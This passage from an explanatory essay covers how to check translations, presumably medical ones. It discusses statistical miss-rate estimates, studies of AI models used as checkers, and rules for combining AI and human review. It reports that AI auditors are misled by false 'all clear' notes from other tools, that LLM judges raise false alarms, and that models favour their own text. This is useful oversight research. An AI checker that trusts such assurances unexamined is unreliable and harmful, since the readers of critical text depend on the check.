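or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses this formula to test how often an AI can pass a task alone, but it applies equally to reviewers. After ten catches out of ten, a reviewer might still miss as many as 26% of such errors. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 errors without a miss, and below 5% takes 59. The same arithmetic applies to correct passages and false alarms. An organisation could spread the planted errors over several months of ordinary work, provided it removed every one before the text went out. This would also make errors less rare for the reviewer, which might counteract the tendency to miss rare ones.

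The formula also helps with text that nobody sends to review. If a translator reads 59 randomly chosen sentences from the unreviewed part and finds none bad, the true rate of bad sentences there is probably below 5%. If the translator reads 299 and finds none bad, the rate is probably below 1%. Without such a sample, a clinic that reviews only flagged text will never count the errors its senders overlook.

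The evidence for the test is still limited. Its designers, who are developing it as a commercial product, have tried the scoring only on simulated candidates. They have not yet shown that people who pass the test catch more errors at work.

### Can AI do the checking?

A current model can check outputs very well when it has everything it needs. In the October 2026 trials behind the same test, a commercial model was given a draft with planted errors and the source material. It corrected all of the errors in 10 of 10 runs on one task and 5 of 5 on another. Most human reviewers in this field do worse, but the trials used short workplace documents and few runs. By the formula above, ten perfect runs out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

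Checking translations is a different task, and an AI checker can flag too many errors in it. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, used GPT-5.2 to judge the reasoning that two small models wrote out before translating. In one example, a model's reasoning rendered a chick's "down" as "plumilla", a pen nib, instead of "plumón", and the mistake carried over into the Spanish translation. GPT-5.2 checked each piece of reasoning five times, and Bao and Carpuat kept only the errors it reported at least three times. Three bilingual people then judged whether the errors were real for 30 sentences in each of two languages.

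| | English to Urdu | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Translations with a major error | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Reasoning errors the judge flagged | 189 | 58 |
| Flags the bilinguals confirmed | 176 (93%) | 29 (50%) |
| Flags the bilinguals rejected | 3 | 22 |

Some of the difference is expected when errors are rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the flags. But rarity can't explain all of it. The reasoning was about equally long in both languages, so a judge with a constant false-alarm rate would have raised about as many false flags in Urdu as in Spanish. By the bilinguals' count, it raised far fewer in Urdu. Perhaps the judge turned to trivial points when it found little else to criticise, or perhaps people who had just seen many bad Urdu translations in a row were more willing to agree with it.

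These flags would make poor warnings for someone sending a Spanish message. In the larger sample of 100 sentences, the judge found at least one error in the reasoning behind 56 of the Spanish translations. If about 17% of these translations were really bad, as in the smaller sample, warning about all 56 would flag at least 47% of the good ones. Unaided English speakers flagged only 27% of the good translations in the COVID-19 experiment. Confirmed errors in the reasoning also often don't reach the translation. In Urdu, the bilinguals saw them there only 41% of the time. Bao and Carpuat did not count the errors the judge missed, so its detection rate is unknown. A judge that looked directly at the source and the translation might do much better than one that looked at the reasoning.

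An AI checker can also rely too much on other programs, particularly when one has already reported no problem. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had AI models look for security flaws in pairs of computer functions, one with a flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing. The experiment covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

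True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of flaws by 11 points in one model and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven others. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy. The models searched for checks that were described as missing in the notes, and often found them, but tended not to search for checks that were described as present.

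People in the translation experiments seem to have done something similar when they trusted unhighlighted text. If an AI reviewer is told that quality estimation found no errors in a leaflet, it may check the leaflet less closely. This is only an analogy, since Liu and Gao tested code and presented each function in isolation. But a clinic can easily avoid the risk by giving the AI reviewer only the two texts.

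Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably solve the problem. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain disappeared on new ones. In a small preliminary trial, the model judged 5 or 6 of 30 pairs correctly when the notes were turned into a checklist, compared with 10 without any notes, because it more often declared code safe after working through the items. Human reviewers using a checklist might do the same, though the trial did not test people.

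Checking each note against the code in a separate step, and then showing the model which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. In translation, the equivalent would be to split an all-clear into separate claims (for example, that the dose is the same in both texts) and check each against the source before anyone relies on the all-clear.

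The checker should probably also come from a different developer than the translator. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites evidence that language models favour their own text. A model that misread a sentence while translating it may also misread it again while checking.

### Putting an AI and a person together

The rule for combining two checkers' verdicts matters as much as each checker's accuracy. Suppose an AI and a bilingual reviewer each catch 80% of bad sentences and wrongly flag 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

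| Rule | Bad sentences caught | Good sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either checker alone | 80% | 10% |
| Change the text if either one flags it | 96% | 19% |
| Change the text only if both flag it | 64% | 1% |

When a missed error could have serious consequences, either checker should be able to stop the text. An organisation is in effect using the second rule of combination, which requires both to agree, if it has an AI screen the text and sends only the flagged sentences to a person, who may dismiss the flag. This saves a lot of work but misses more errors than either checker would alone. If the two tend to overlook the same errors, the gain from letting either one stop the text will be smaller than in the table, and in the worst case there will be none.

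The order of the checks also matters. Liu and Gao cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. A reviewer could therefore compare the texts before seeing what the AI has flagged. This gives up the time the AI might have saved, but the reviewer won't skim a passage because the AI has already cleared it. In the United States, the law allows a hospital to add an AI check to a qualified translator's review of critical medical text, but not to use the check to decide which critical passages the translator can skip.
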